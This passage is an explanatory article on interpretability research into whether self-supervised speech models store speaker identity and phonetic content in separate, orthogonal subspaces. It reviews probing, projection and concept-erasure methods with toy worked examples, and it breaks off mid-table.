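# Speaker and content in speech models as a test of whether neural features separate cleanly

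## How speech models represent who speaks and what is said

A speech model is a neural network that turns recorded audio into vectors (lists of numbers), which other programs use to transcribe the words, recognise the speaker or generate new speech. Each vector can reflect both what the person said (the content) and whose voice it was. When a vector holds both, are they stored separately, so that someone could read or delete one without changing the other?

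Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, care whether features separate cleanly because they want to read, remove or steer one concept without affecting the others. Many of them work from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. Methods built on this hypothesis go wrong where directions for different concepts overlap.

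Speech is a practical test case because recordings can be labeled for both speaker and content. LibriSpeech, a widely used corpus of volunteers reading audiobooks, lists the reader of every recording, and alignment software can use the transcript to identify the speech sound, or phone, at each moment. Speaker and content can also vary independently, since one person can say any sentence. In some corpora, several speakers say the same sentences. One example is VCTK, which *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) uses to test voice conversion. Earlier researchers had mostly studied what information speech models hold and in which layer. In *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023) studied how that information is spread over the dimensions of the models' vectors, and knew of no previous study that had examined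 this in detail.

### From audio to vectors

These models usually take audio sampled 16,000 times per second. The first stage, a convolutional encoder, slides along the sound wave and produces one vector every 10 or 20 milliseconds, depending on the model. The slice of audio used to compute one vector is called a frame. In wav2vec 2.0, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and starts 20 milliseconds after the previous one, so neighbouring frames overlap by 5 milliseconds.

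A second stage then adds context. In some models this stage is an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from frame to frame; in others it is a Transformer, which can use the whole recording to compute the vector for each frame. A fiftieth of a second of an "s" may reveal little about who is talking, but after the second stage the vector for that moment can also include information from the rest of the utterance.

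In a typical Transformer speech model, each of the 12 layers turns three seconds of speech into about 150 vectors of 768 numbers each. Researchers have to choose which layer to use and whether to average its vectors. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) averages all frames of an utterance into one vector before testing it. *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations* (Mohamed, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps single frames, to look for speaker and phone in the same vectors.

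### How the models learn

Four models appear repeatedly in this research. All are self-supervised, meaning they learn by predicting some parts of the audio from other parts, without transcripts or speaker labels. The table lists the versions that Mohamed and colleagues compare.

| Model | Step between frames | Numbers per vector | Training audio | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | 10 ms | 512 | 6,000 hours | pick out the true future frame |
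| HuBERT (base) | 20 ms | 768 | 960 hours | name the cluster of a hidden frame |
| wav2vec 2.0 (base) | 20 ms | 768 | 960 hours | pick out the true hidden frame |
| WavLM (base) | 20 ms | 768 | 960 hours | as HuBERT, with noise or a second voice mixed in |

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced contrastive predictive coding (CPC) in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). The network summarizes the audio so far in a context vector c. For each of the next 12 frames, up to 120 milliseconds ahead, it then scores the true encoder vector against wrong ones ("negatives"). Each candidate vector z gets the score z·Wc, where W is a matrix learned separately for each distance ahead. The training loss is −log[exp(true candidate's score) / Σ exp(score)], where the sum covers all candidates, so the loss falls as the true candidate's score rises relative to the others. Nguyen,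 de Seyssel and colleagues built a larger version, CPC-big, in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (2020). It has a four-layer LSTM, and a small Transformer replaces W.

Liu and colleagues note that in CPC-big, the negatives come from the same speaker as the true frame. Because all the candidates share the same voice, the voice doesn't help identify the true frame, so the loss doesn't directly reward encoding the speaker. The loss doesn't penalize it either, and information about the voice may well help the network predict that speaker's next vowel.

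*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar task but hides stretches from the middle of the recording, about half of all time steps. The Transformer receives what remains on both sides. For each hidden step, it has to distinguish the true vector, rounded off using a learned codebook, from 100 distractors. These come from other hidden steps of the same utterance, so every candidate again has the same speaker.

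*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to predict which group each hidden frame belongs to. It first sorts all frames into 100 groups with k-means, a simple clustering algorithm, using 39 numbers that describe each frame's spectrum and how it is changing. For a second round, it sorts the frames into 500 groups using vectors from a middle layer of the first network, then trains a new network to predict those groups. The method works because the groups correlate with speech sounds, but k-means can still put a high voice and a low voice saying the same vowel into different groups.

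In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) keep HuBERT's task but make the input harder. They mix noise or part of another utterance into some of the recordings, over less than half the length, and train the network to predict the groups for the original recording. When two voices are present, the network must follow the main speaker, which Chen and colleagues intend to preserve speaker identity in the vectors. Of the four models' training tasks, WavLM's most clearly rewards representing the voice.

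None of the four losses contains a term for keeping voice and content apart. Hsu and colleagues say at the start of their paper that a high-fidelity representation would include disentangled aspects of content and delivery, but HuBERT's loss rewards only correct guesses about groups. Any separation in these models is a by-product of prediction, which makes them more informative about networks in general than a model trained to separate the two.

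### Directions, subspaces, projections and probes

A toy network that produces vectors of three numbers is enough to explain the tools. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, each say the sounds "s" and "a", and the network produces the vectors in the second column.

| Frame | Vector | Reading along v | Vector after removing v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "s" | (1.2, 1.6, 5) | 2 | (0, 0, 5) |
| Ben, "s" | (−1.2, −1.6, 5) | −2 | (0, 0, 5) |
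| Anna, "a" | (1.2, 1.6, 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Ben, "a" | (−1.2, −1.6, 1) | −2 | (0, 0, 1) |

A direction is an arrow of length 1 in this space. Let v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A vector's reading along v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. For Anna's "s", this is 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 + 5 × 0 = 2. Projecting the vector onto v keeps only the part that lies along v, which is 2 × v = (1.2, 1.6, 0). Subtracting that part from the vector removes the direction. For any vector z, the result is z′ = z − (z·v)v, where z·v is the reading along v. Liu and colleagues use this step on real speech vectors. In the last column, Anna's "s" and Ben's "s" have become the same vector.

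A linear probe is a small classifier that computes weighted sums of this kind and picks the label with the highest score. Researchers train it on labelled examples without changing the speech model. A speaker probe could label a frame "Anna" whenever the reading along v is above 0. This probe is always right before the removal, but afterwards the reading is 0 for every frame and the probe does no better than guessing. A phone probe that checks whether the third number exceeds 3 is right both before and after, because this toy network stores speaker and phone in orthogonal (perpendicular) directions.

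Suppose the network instead marked "s" by adding 4 to the first number and leaving the third at 0. Ben's "s" becomes (2.8, −1.6, 0) and its reading along v is 0.4, so the old speaker probe misclassifies Ben as Anna. Removing v now also weakens the distinction between phones, shrinking the distance between "s" and "a" from 4 to 3.2. A newly trained speaker probe would still be perfectly accurate using only the second number, which is 1.6 for Anna and −1.6 for Ben whatever they say. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even when the speaker and phone directions overlap. Mohamed and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier probing studies, which showed that a straight boundary can divide the classes but revealed little about how the model arranges the information.

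With 40 speakers instead of two, one direction is rarely enough, so researchers look for a subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. In the toy example, v and (0, 0, 1) span a plane. If the columns of a matrix U are directions at right angles to one another, then P = UUᵀ projects any vector z onto their subspace, and z − Pz is what remains outside it. Concept erasure, the practice of making a chosen concept unreadable, usually relies on such a projection. Under the definition in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026), any subspace can be a candidate for "the speaker subspace", and the task is to measure how good a candidate it is.

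A probe's score means little without a chance baseline. Liu and colleagues analyse a part of LibriSpeech with 40 speakers and about eight minutes of speech from each, so random guessing would be 2.5% accurate. If erasing speaker information lowered a probe's accuracy from 99% to 20%, the probe would still be right eight times as often as chance. Phones need a different baseline because some are far more common than others. Naowarat and colleagues use a classifier that always predicts the most frequent class.

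Two further checks are common. One is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, as van den Oord and colleagues do, because even an untrained network passes on some information about the sound. The other concerns the power of the probe. Chiu and colleagues point out that a weak probe can miss information that the network encodes in a complicated way, while a strong one may succeed through its own capacity, so it is unclear how much the representation contributed.

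### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Voice conversion, which reproduces the words of a recording in another person's voice, needs speaker and content to be separated. In many current systems, one network extracts the content, another summarises the target speaker in a vector, and a synthesiser combines the two, often with pitch as a third input. If the content features still carry traces of the original speaker, these can reach the output. The problem extends beyond voice conversion. Torres, Roebel and Obin (2026) point out in *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* that speech translation and multimodal language models also rely on content representations.

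In *An Overview of Voice Conversion and its Challenges*, Sisman, Yamagishi and colleagues (2020) list the features of a speaker's voice as short-term features of the sound, such as its spectrum, prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech), sentence structure and choice of words. Voice conversion keeps the words fixed by definition, so it can change only the sound and the prosody.

Voice anonymisation hides who is speaking and keeps the content. It mostly uses the same techniques, but the target is an invented "pseudo-speaker" who should not sound like any known person. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, adds that some systems instead use a real person's voice from a database, which is closer to impersonation. The main benchmark is the VoicePrivacy Challenge. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026)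 sets out its fourth edition, which has one track for English and another for four languages. Systems must preserve the speaker's emotional state as well as the words.

The challenge treats privacy as a game between a user, who shares anonymised recordings, and an attacker, who tries to link them to a person. In the version that *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes, the attacker has other recordings of each speaker and a copy of the anonymisation system. The attacker anonymises those recordings with the system and trains a speaker verifier on speech anonymised in the same way. The verifier is a program that decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

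The verifier gives each pair of recordings a similarity score and accepts the pair as the same speaker if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the share of different-speaker pairs it wrongly accepts but increases the share of same-speaker pairs it wrongly rejects. The equal error rate (EER) is the value of these two shares at the threshold where they are equal. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5 of 100 same-speaker pairs and, at the same threshold, wrongly accepts 50 of 1,000 different-speaker pairs, its EER is 5%. A perfect verifier has an EER of 0%. A verifier that scores at random has an EER of 50%, because if it accepts a share f of all pairs, it wrongly accepts f of the different-speaker pairs and wrongly rejects 1 − f of the same-speaker pairs, and these are equal when f is 50%. Developers of speaker recognition systems aim for a low EER, while those trying to hide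 speakers' identities aim for one near 50%.

Replacing the speech with silence also gives 50%, so a second measure is needed to check that the words are still recognisable. The word error rate (WER) compares a speech recogniser's output with the true transcript. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the transcript. If the speaker said "please call me back before noon" and the recogniser returns "please fall back before new noon", it has substituted "fall" for "call", deleted "me" and inserted "new", so the WER is 3/6, or 50%.

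### Five senses of "separate"

Naowarat and colleagues observe that studies have made different, often unstated, assumptions about what it means for a subspace to represent a concept. The word "separate" is similarly ambiguous. For speaker and content, it can mean any of the following, and a model may satisfy one but not another.

- Orthogonal: the directions that distinguish speakers lie at right angles to those that distinguish phones.
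- Contained: a single subspace, preferably a small one, holds all the speaker information.
- Undecodable elsewhere: no probe or verifier can recognise the speaker from what lies outside that subspace.
- Removed by training: a model trained to discard the speaker produces content vectors with no trace of the voice.
- Independent in the world: what people say, and the timing and accent with which they say it, gives no clue to who they are.

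## Whether speaker and phone directions are orthogonal

The claim that speech models encode speaker and phone in orthogonal directions goes back to Liu and colleagues, who expected this result before they measured it. They reasoned that because speaker and phone vary independently, a representation that predicts speech well and efficiently should give each its own orthogonal subspace. They tested three models that predict upcoming audio: CPC-big, a smaller CPC model, and APC (autoregressive predictive coding), which predicts a future frame directly instead of picking it out from wrong candidates.

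### Comparing averages

Liu and colleagues take the vector for every frame of speech from their 40 LibriSpeech readers, excluding silence and noise, and compute one average vector per speaker and one for each of the 39 phones. The readers all use a broadly similar mix of phones, so the differences between phones mostly cancel out in a speaker's average, leaving the effects of the voice, the microphone and the room. Differences between voices cancel out in the same way in a phone's average.

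The next step is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA on the speaker averages gives the speaker directions, and PCA on the phone averages gives the phone directions. When Liu and colleagues ran PCA on the raw frames instead, it took far more computation and no clear pattern appeared, so the result depends on the averaging.

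The absolute value of the dot product measures how closely two directions align, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical or opposite ones. In CPC-big, the similarity between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its closest phone direction averages 0.13 and never exceeds 0.26. These values correspond to angles of about 83 and 75 degrees.

They also average the frames for each of the 1,560 combinations of speaker and phone and run PCA on the averages. Of the 13 strongest joint directions, ten line up only with phone directions and one only with a speaker direction, although there are about as many speakers as phones. The strongest direction runs from fricatives and affricates (sounds like "s" and "ch") to vowels and looks the same for every speaker. The second and third carry both speaker and phone information, because they separate male from female readers and also keep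 the phones in a consistent order.

These two mixed directions needn't be an exception to orthogonality, because PCA chooses directions only by how much variation they account for. Suppose gender varies along (1, 0) and some contrast between phones varies by the same amount along (0, 1). PCA may then return (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7), each with an absolute similarity of 0.7 to both the gender and phone directions, even though those are perpendicular. In a related result, Liu and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.169 between a leading speaker direction and a leading phone direction.

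### A baseline for 0.13

Almost any two directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.13 means little by itself. The dot product of a random direction with a fixed one averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044. The figure for each speaker direction is its largest dot product with any of the 39 phone directions, ignoring sign. The largest of 39 draws from a normal distribution, ignoring sign, averages about 2.4 standard deviations, so a random direction would have a similarity of about 2.4 × 0.044 ≈ 0.11 to the closest phone direction.

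The real speaker directions have a similarity of 0.13 to the phone directions, slightly higher than random directions would have. The gap is wider for the most similar pair, which reaches 0.26 in CPC-big. Among all 780 pairs of 20 random directions and 39 phone directions, the largest similarity would be about 0.15. By this standard, training may not have separated speaker from phone at all.

But the standard is too strict, because it assumes that the vectors use all 512 dimensions equally. Mohamed and colleagues estimated the proportion of dimensions that the frame vectors use evenly, and got values between nearly 0 and 0.18 across models and layers. Nobody knows the right number to use instead of 512, but if the variation were confined to 50 dimensions, the same calculation would give about 0.34 for unrelated directions, and 0.13 would look very low.

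An untrained network avoids this problem because it has the same architecture, receives the same audio and can squeeze its vectors into a few dimensions just as a trained one can, but has learned nothing. If its speaker and phone directions were as perpendicular as those of the trained network, the orthogonality would come from the audio or the architecture. Mohamed and colleagues found that in an untrained CPC-big, the first two speaker directions align very strongly with the first two phone directions. The separation in the trained CPC-big therefore comes from training. Even more pairs align in log Mel features, which record the energy in 40 frequency bands, as we would expect if loudness and the balance of high and low frequencies distinguish both phones and recordings.

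The similarity between two estimates of the same direction, made from different recordings, is also useful as an upper reference point. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) measures this for emotion directions in a speech model, computing each direction separately from two halves of a group of ten speakers. The anger direction from one half had a similarity of 0.65 to the anger direction from the other half and 0.60 to the surprise direction, so the two emotions were barely distinguishable. For sadness, the similarity between the two estimates was 0.58 higher than the similarity to any other emotion. Liu and colleagues give no such figure for their speaker directions, but they test whether directions found from one group of speakers work on another.

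### Removing the speaker directions

If speaker and phone directions are orthogonal, projecting out the speaker directions should make the speaker unreadable and leave the phones intact. Liu and colleagues did this in two ways. First they found the speaker directions of the 40 readers and removed all 40 from the same readers' vectors. Then they found speaker directions from 251 other readers and removed the top 57, which account for 98% of the variation between those readers' averages. After each removal, they trained new linear probes to identify the speaker from a single 10-millisecond frame.

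The rival method tested was centring, which subtracts the average vector of a speaker or an utterance from each of its frames. The table gives error rates for CPC-big.

| Treatment | Speaker error | Phone error | Across-speaker ABX error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 25.18% | 4.11% |
| Subtract each speaker's average | 76.07% | 25.19% | 3.97% |
| Remove these speakers' directions | 82.30% | 25.37% | 3.77% |
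| Subtract each utterance's average | 69.04% | not reported | 4.03% |
| Remove other speakers' directions | 65.52% | not reported | 3.80% |
| Random guessing | 97.5% | – | 50% |

The last column comes from the ABX test, which needs no trained probe. The test compares three stretches of speech, each three phones long. Two contain the same sequence, such as "aba", and the third contains a different one, such as "apa". An error occurs when the first "aba" lies closer to "apa" than to the second "aba". In the across-speaker version, the first "aba" comes from a different speaker than the other two stretches, so differences between voices can cause errors.

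After the speaker directions are removed, a probe still identifies the speaker 17.7% of the time, seven times as often as chance. Its error rises from 0.45% to 82.3%, which Liu and colleagues describe as removing nearly all the speaker information, but chance error is 97.5%. With directions learned from other speakers, the probe is right 34.5% of the time, nearly 14 times as often as chance. This second figure matters more in practice, because someone who wants to hide a new speaker's identity won't have that person's average in advance. Beyond about 50 directions, removing more raises the speaker error only slowly, and the ABX error starts to get worse.

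Liu and colleagues do not explain what the probe still detects. At least in the first experiment, it can't be a difference between the averages they computed, because removing all 40 directions makes those averages identical.

The change for phones, from 25.18% to 25.37%, is what orthogonality predicts, but it is limited evidence. Removing 40 random directions of the 512 might do equally little harm, and Liu and colleagues report no such control. The ABX results are more convincing because the across-speaker error falls, and there is no obvious reason why removing random directions would help. The error falls by 8%, and by 17% in the smaller CPC model (from 8.10% to 6.73%), so the removed directions were mostly interfering with phone comparisons.

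Centring does surprisingly well in the same table. Compared with projection, it removes slightly less speaker information for known speakers and slightly more for new ones, though it improves the ABX results less. With rescaling added, it also reaches 83% speaker error for known speakers. For APC, centring beats projection on the across-speaker ABX test as well. Projection's advantage is partly practical, because it can process each frame as it arrives if the directions are computed beforehand, while centring has to wait for the end of the utterance.

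### Cumulative residual variance

A table of similarities between 40 speaker directions and 39 phone directions is hard to summarize. It also gives all directions equal weight, though an overlap between two strong directions matters more than one between two weak ones. Mohamed and colleagues therefore introduced cumulative residual variance (CRV), a single number that measures how orthogonal one set of averages is to another.

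CRV measures how close the phone averages are to being orthogonal to the speaker averages. To compute it, they rank the speaker directions by the share of speaker variance each accounts for. They remove the strongest direction from the phone averages and measure how much phone variance is left, then remove the second as well, and continue down the list. CRV is the area under the curve of remaining phone variance plotted against the speaker variance removed so far. A CRV of 1 means that removing the speaker directions leaves all of the phone variance intact.

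Suppose there are only two speaker directions, which account for 80% and 20% of the speaker variance. Suppose also that 10% of the phone variance lies along the first and 30% along the second. Removing the first leaves 90% of the phone variance and removing both leaves 60%, so CRV is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If the phone percentages were swapped, CRV would be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68. The total overlap is 40% in both cases, but it lowers CRV more when most of it lies along the direction on which speakers differ most.

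The same procedure can measure how evenly a set of averages, such as the phone averages, is spread across directions. To do this, it removes the averages' own directions one at a time. If all the variance lay along one direction, nothing would remain after the first step and the area under the curve would be 0. If the variance were spread equally over many directions, the curve would fall steadily and the area would approach 0.5. Mohamed and colleagues call this even spread isotropy.

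They applied both measures to six trained models: the four introduced earlier (CPC-big, HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM), WavLM+ and data2vec. WavLM+ is a version of WavLM trained on about 100 times as much audio. Data2vec learns to predict the internal vectors that a second copy of the network computes from the unmasked recording. The baselines were log Mel features and untrained versions of CPC-big and HuBERT.

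In all six trained models, speaker and phone directions are highly orthogonal. The untrained CPC-big scores lowest on orthogonality, below even the log Mel features, because its strongest speaker and phone directions coincide. In the last layers of the untrained HuBERT, however, the directions are already fairly orthogonal, though less so than in the trained models. So part of the orthogonality in the Transformers may come from the architecture, and only the difference from the untrained network can be attributed to training.

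Mohamed and colleagues then tested whether phones are easier to decode from layers where speaker and phone directions are more orthogonal. For each model, they ranked the layers by CRV and by the accuracy of a linear phone probe on speakers not used to train it, then correlated the two rankings. The correlation is between 0.54 and 0.78 for the five Transformers and 1.0 for CPC-big, which has many fewer layers and therefore fewer data points. Across all models, it is 0.54.

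The even spread of the phone averages predicts phone accuracy better than orthogonality does. Its correlation with accuracy is 0.69 to 0.9 within the trained models and 0.94 when all models, including baselines, are pooled. Some of that 0.94 reflects the gap between trained and untrained networks, but within the Transformers, spread also correlates with accuracy more strongly than orthogonality does. CPC-big is the exception, since its correlation between orthogonality and accuracy is 1.0. Spreading the phones out evenly appears to matter more for recognising them than keeping speaker and phone directions orthogonal. Neither correlation shows cause and effect, since training could improve phone accuracy and produce orthogonal directions without one depending on the other.

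The pattern is much weaker for speakers. Orthogonality correlates with speaker accuracy only when the data are pooled, not within any single model. Training also doesn't always help a linear probe recognise speakers. In the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec, the probe is less accurate than in an untrained network.

### Other languages and tone

All of these results concern English. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) measured CRV in four wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and tested each model on all four languages and on Thai. Speaker and phone averages were largely orthogonal in every combination, even when a model was tested on a language it was not trained on, and the choice of languages made no consistent difference.

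They also used the tone languages to test why orthogonality arises. If it follows from statistical independence, as Liu and colleagues supposed, other properties that vary independently should be orthogonal too, and partly linked properties should be less so. In Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai, a syllable's pitch pattern distinguishes words. Pitch also distinguishes speakers, although listeners hear a tone relative to the speaker's usual range.

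Tone was largely orthogonal to both speaker and phone, though less than speaker and phone are to each other. For tone and speaker, the trained models were also closer to the untrained baseline, so training separates these two less. Tone and phone were most orthogonal in Mandarin, less in Vietnamese and least in Thai. Gubian and colleagues measured how strongly tones and phones depend on each other in each language, on a scale from 0 (complete independence) to 1 (complete dependence). The dependence between tones and syllable-final consonants was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai, and the languages ranked in the same order for the other parts of the syllable.

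The match supports the hypothesis, but three languages can be ordered in only six ways, so a match would occur by chance one time in six. Gubian and colleagues call the evidence far from conclusive.

### Adding phonological features

Linguists describe each phone as a combination of phonological features, such as voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) and the place where the tongue or lips block the air. "B" and "p" both use the lips, and "d" and "t" both use the tip of the tongue. In each pair, only the first phone is voiced. If a model stored voicing as one direction, subtracting the vector for "t" from the vector for "d" and adding the result to the vector for "p" should give a vector close to the one for "b".

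Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested 236 such sets of four phones in hand-labelled English speech. They counted a set as a success if the calculated vector's similarity to real examples of the target phone fell between that of a random other phone and that of another example of the target. In the last layers of the large versions of HuBERT and WavLM, 94% and 92% of the sets succeeded. The best layer of wav2vec 2.0 reached 61%. Two kinds of spectral features, computed without a neural network, reached 19% and 0%.

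The test is fairly lenient, because in the example "p" alone would probably be closer to "b" than a random phone is. The better of the two baselines rose from 19% to 67% when Choi and colleagues cut each phone out of the recording before computing the spectral features instead of afterwards.

Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. They computed a direction for each of eight features by subtracting the average vector of phones without the feature from the average vector of phones with it. They then added a multiple of that direction to the WavLM vectors of a single phone and turned the result back into sound. For all eight features, the acoustic measurements changed in the way phonetics predicts, and the change grew gradually with the multiple. Adding the rounding direction to the vowel "ee" lowered its resonances, as rounding the lips does, even though English has no rounded version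 of that vowel.

Feature directions are not all orthogonal. Directions for vowels are nearly perpendicular to those for consonants, but nasal and voiced point in similar directions, and "high" and "low" vowels point in nearly opposite ones. This fits the hypothesis about independence, since nearly all nasal consonants are voiced and no vowel is both high and low. A feature's direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. A voicing direction computed from one pair of phones, such as "b" and "p", typically has a similarity of about 0.5 to the one computed from all consonants, even with hundreds of recordings of each phone.

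### Previous, current and next phones

A frame's vector also contains information about the neighbouring sounds. If the model used the same voicing direction for the current phone and the previous one, a large value along it could mean that either was voiced. The same five researchers tested how models avoid this ambiguity in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026). They took the middle frame of each phone and sorted these frames by whether the current phone was voiced, then repeated the sorting for each of the two phones before and after it. The difference between the average voiced and unvoiced frames gave a separate voicing direction for each position, and they did the same for seven other features.

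Directions for different positions were approximately orthogonal. The features had much the same relations to each other within each position, as if one arrangement were repeated in separate subspaces. The directions got shorter with distance from the current phone, so more distant neighbours influence the vector less.

The contents of these subspaces change at phone boundaries. As the audio moves from an unvoiced phone to a voiced one, the reading for "the next phone is voiced" falls and the reading for "the current phone is voiced" rises. On average, the two readings cross at the boundary that human annotators marked. A fixed time window around each frame would not produce this pattern.

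Choi and colleagues found the pattern in every layer of all three models they tested. However, their main comparison is between pairs of directions within a position and pairs across positions. The pairs within a position include opposites such as high and low, which are bound to be similar in absolute value. An untrained network would have been a useful extra baseline, as it was for speaker and phone.

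### What averages leave out

All the orthogonality results so far compare averages, and a pattern in averages may not hold for single frames or words. In *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, for example, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) averaged HuBERT's vectors over many words of the same length and found that the averages traced nearly a full circle from the start of a word to its end. An untrained HuBERT produced a flatter version of the same circle. The difference became clear only when they used the circles to find the boundaries of individual words, which worked well with the trained model but not the untrained one.

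Averages can also hide information completely. Suppose the toy network with Anna and Ben has a fourth number, which is +1 for Anna's "s" and Ben's "a", and −1 for Anna's "a" and Ben's "s". This number averages 0 for each speaker and each phone, so PCA on the speaker averages or the phone averages misses it, and the speaker and phone directions are still exactly perpendicular. But removing the speaker direction v leaves Anna's "s" at (0, 0, 5, 1) and Ben's at (0, 0, 5, −1), so the fourth number still identifies the speaker in every "s" frame.

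Voice conversion experiments suggest that real models hold a good deal of speaker information of this kind. In *LinearVC*, Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) used simple transformations to change one speaker's WavLM vectors into another's, then turned the result into audio. They measured how well a verifier could distinguish the converted speech from real recordings of the target, so a higher equal error rate means a better imitation. Adding the same offset to every frame, to match the two speakers' averages, changed the voice noticeably but gave an error rate of only 7.7%. Rotating the vectors (with reflections allowed) gave 27.7%, and an unrestricted linear transformation gave 31.8%. The words stayed intelligible throughout, with word error rates between 5.0% and 5.5%.

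Kamper and colleagues read this as evidence that speaker and content occupy different subspaces. It also means that two voices differ in more than their average vectors. A rotation moves the vector for "s" one way and the vector for "a" another, so the difference between two speakers depends on the phone, as in the toy example.

*Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization* (Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same idea. It models a speaker's vectors as C × S, where C is a table of content vectors shared by all speakers and S is a transformation specific to the speaker. The speaker's average is then the average content vector multiplied by S, so it depends only on what S does to that one vector. If the content vectors averaged 0, every speaker's average would also be 0, and PCA on these averages would find no speaker subspace, however different the voices sounded.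 The model is an approximation, but it fits WavLM's features well enough for good voice conversion.

Even if the averages are perpendicular, therefore, any amount of speaker information could lie outside the speaker subspace. The removal test already detected some there. Naowarat and colleagues also tried five ways of estimating that subspace in HuBERT, and all five left information about new speakers outside it.

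## Whether one subspace holds all the speaker information

A subspace contains the speaker information if a probe can recognise speakers from the part of a representation inside it but not from the part outside it. Naowarat and colleagues turned this definition into two scores that work for any candidate subspace, and added two more that measure the subspace's effect on a second concept, such as the phone.

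### Four scores

To score a subspace, they split each frame's vector into the part inside it and the part outside it, then train new linear probes on each part. For a speaker subspace, the scores are:

| Score | What it measures | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | speaker accuracy inside the subspace | speaker accuracy on the whole vector |
| Leakage score | speaker accuracy outside it | accuracy of always naming the most frequent speaker |
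| Purity | phone error rate inside it | error rate of always naming the most frequent phone |
| Interference | phone error rate outside it | phone error rate on the whole vector |

Retention and purity should be high, and the leakage score and interference should be low. Retention and the leakage score together measure containment, while purity and interference measure disentanglement. Earlier researchers who studied erasure typically reported only the leakage score and interference, which they called guardedness and collateral damage. Those who studied probes mostly cared about retention.

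The scores mean little if a probe can hardly recognise speakers from the full vector, because almost any subspace will then get a good leakage score.

### A speaker stored twice

Retention and the leakage score can both be high. Suppose a toy network's first and third numbers are both +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and its second number represents the phone.

| Frame | Vector | After removing the first number |
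|---|---|---|
| Anna, "s" | (1, 5, 1) | (0, 5, 1) |
| Ben, "s" | (−1, 5, −1) | (0, 5, −1) |
| Anna, "a" | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| Ben, "a" | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |

If the speaker subspace is the first number alone, a probe that checks its sign is always right, so retention is 100%. Once that number is removed, a new probe can use the third number instead, so leakage is also 100%. The first number carries no information about the phone, so purity is 50%, the ideal for two equally common phones, and interference is 0%. Three of the four scores are perfect, even though removing this subspace hides none of the speaker information. The third number would get the same scores, so there is no reason to call one of them, rather than the other, "the" speaker direction.

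High accuracy along a direction therefore shows only that the concept can be read there. If someone found the first number with a probe and then deleted it, they would have to train a second probe to find the other copy.

The averages work better in this example. The difference between Anna's average and Ben's lies along (0.71, 0, 0.71), and removing that one direction turns both speakers' "s" into (0, 5, 0).

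Real networks have similar redundancy. An older erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, removes the directions it uses, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) used it to remove information about 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the text model BERT. The older method deleted 360 directions over 20 rounds, compared with 17 for the paper's own method, but a new probe trained on what it left still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

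### Reading a speaker and removing one

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of finding a subspace from labelled examples:

- Logistic regression trains a linear probe and takes the directions of its weights.
- Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) looks for directions along which the speaker averages are far apart compared with the spread of each speaker's own frames.
- Centroid PCA, the method that Liu and colleagues used in 2023, takes the directions that the speaker averages span.
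- The covariance method takes the directions in which the vectors correlate with the speaker labels. These are almost the same as the centroid PCA directions.
- LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from the same covariance but also corrects for correlations among the numbers in the vector.

Logistic regression and LDA find directions useful for identifying the speaker. Centroid PCA and the covariance method find the differences between the speakers' averages, which erasure has to remove. The two kinds of direction can differ, as they do in a second toy network. It adds (1, 0) to the vector when the speaker is Anna and (−1, 0) when it is Ben, then adds (2, 2) for "a" and (−2, −2) for "s".

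| Frame | Vector | First number minus second | After setting the first number to 0 | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, "a" | (3, 2) | 1 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ben, "a" | (1, 2) | −1 | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Anna, "s" | (−1, −2) | 1 | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Ben, "s" | (−3, −2) | −1 | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |

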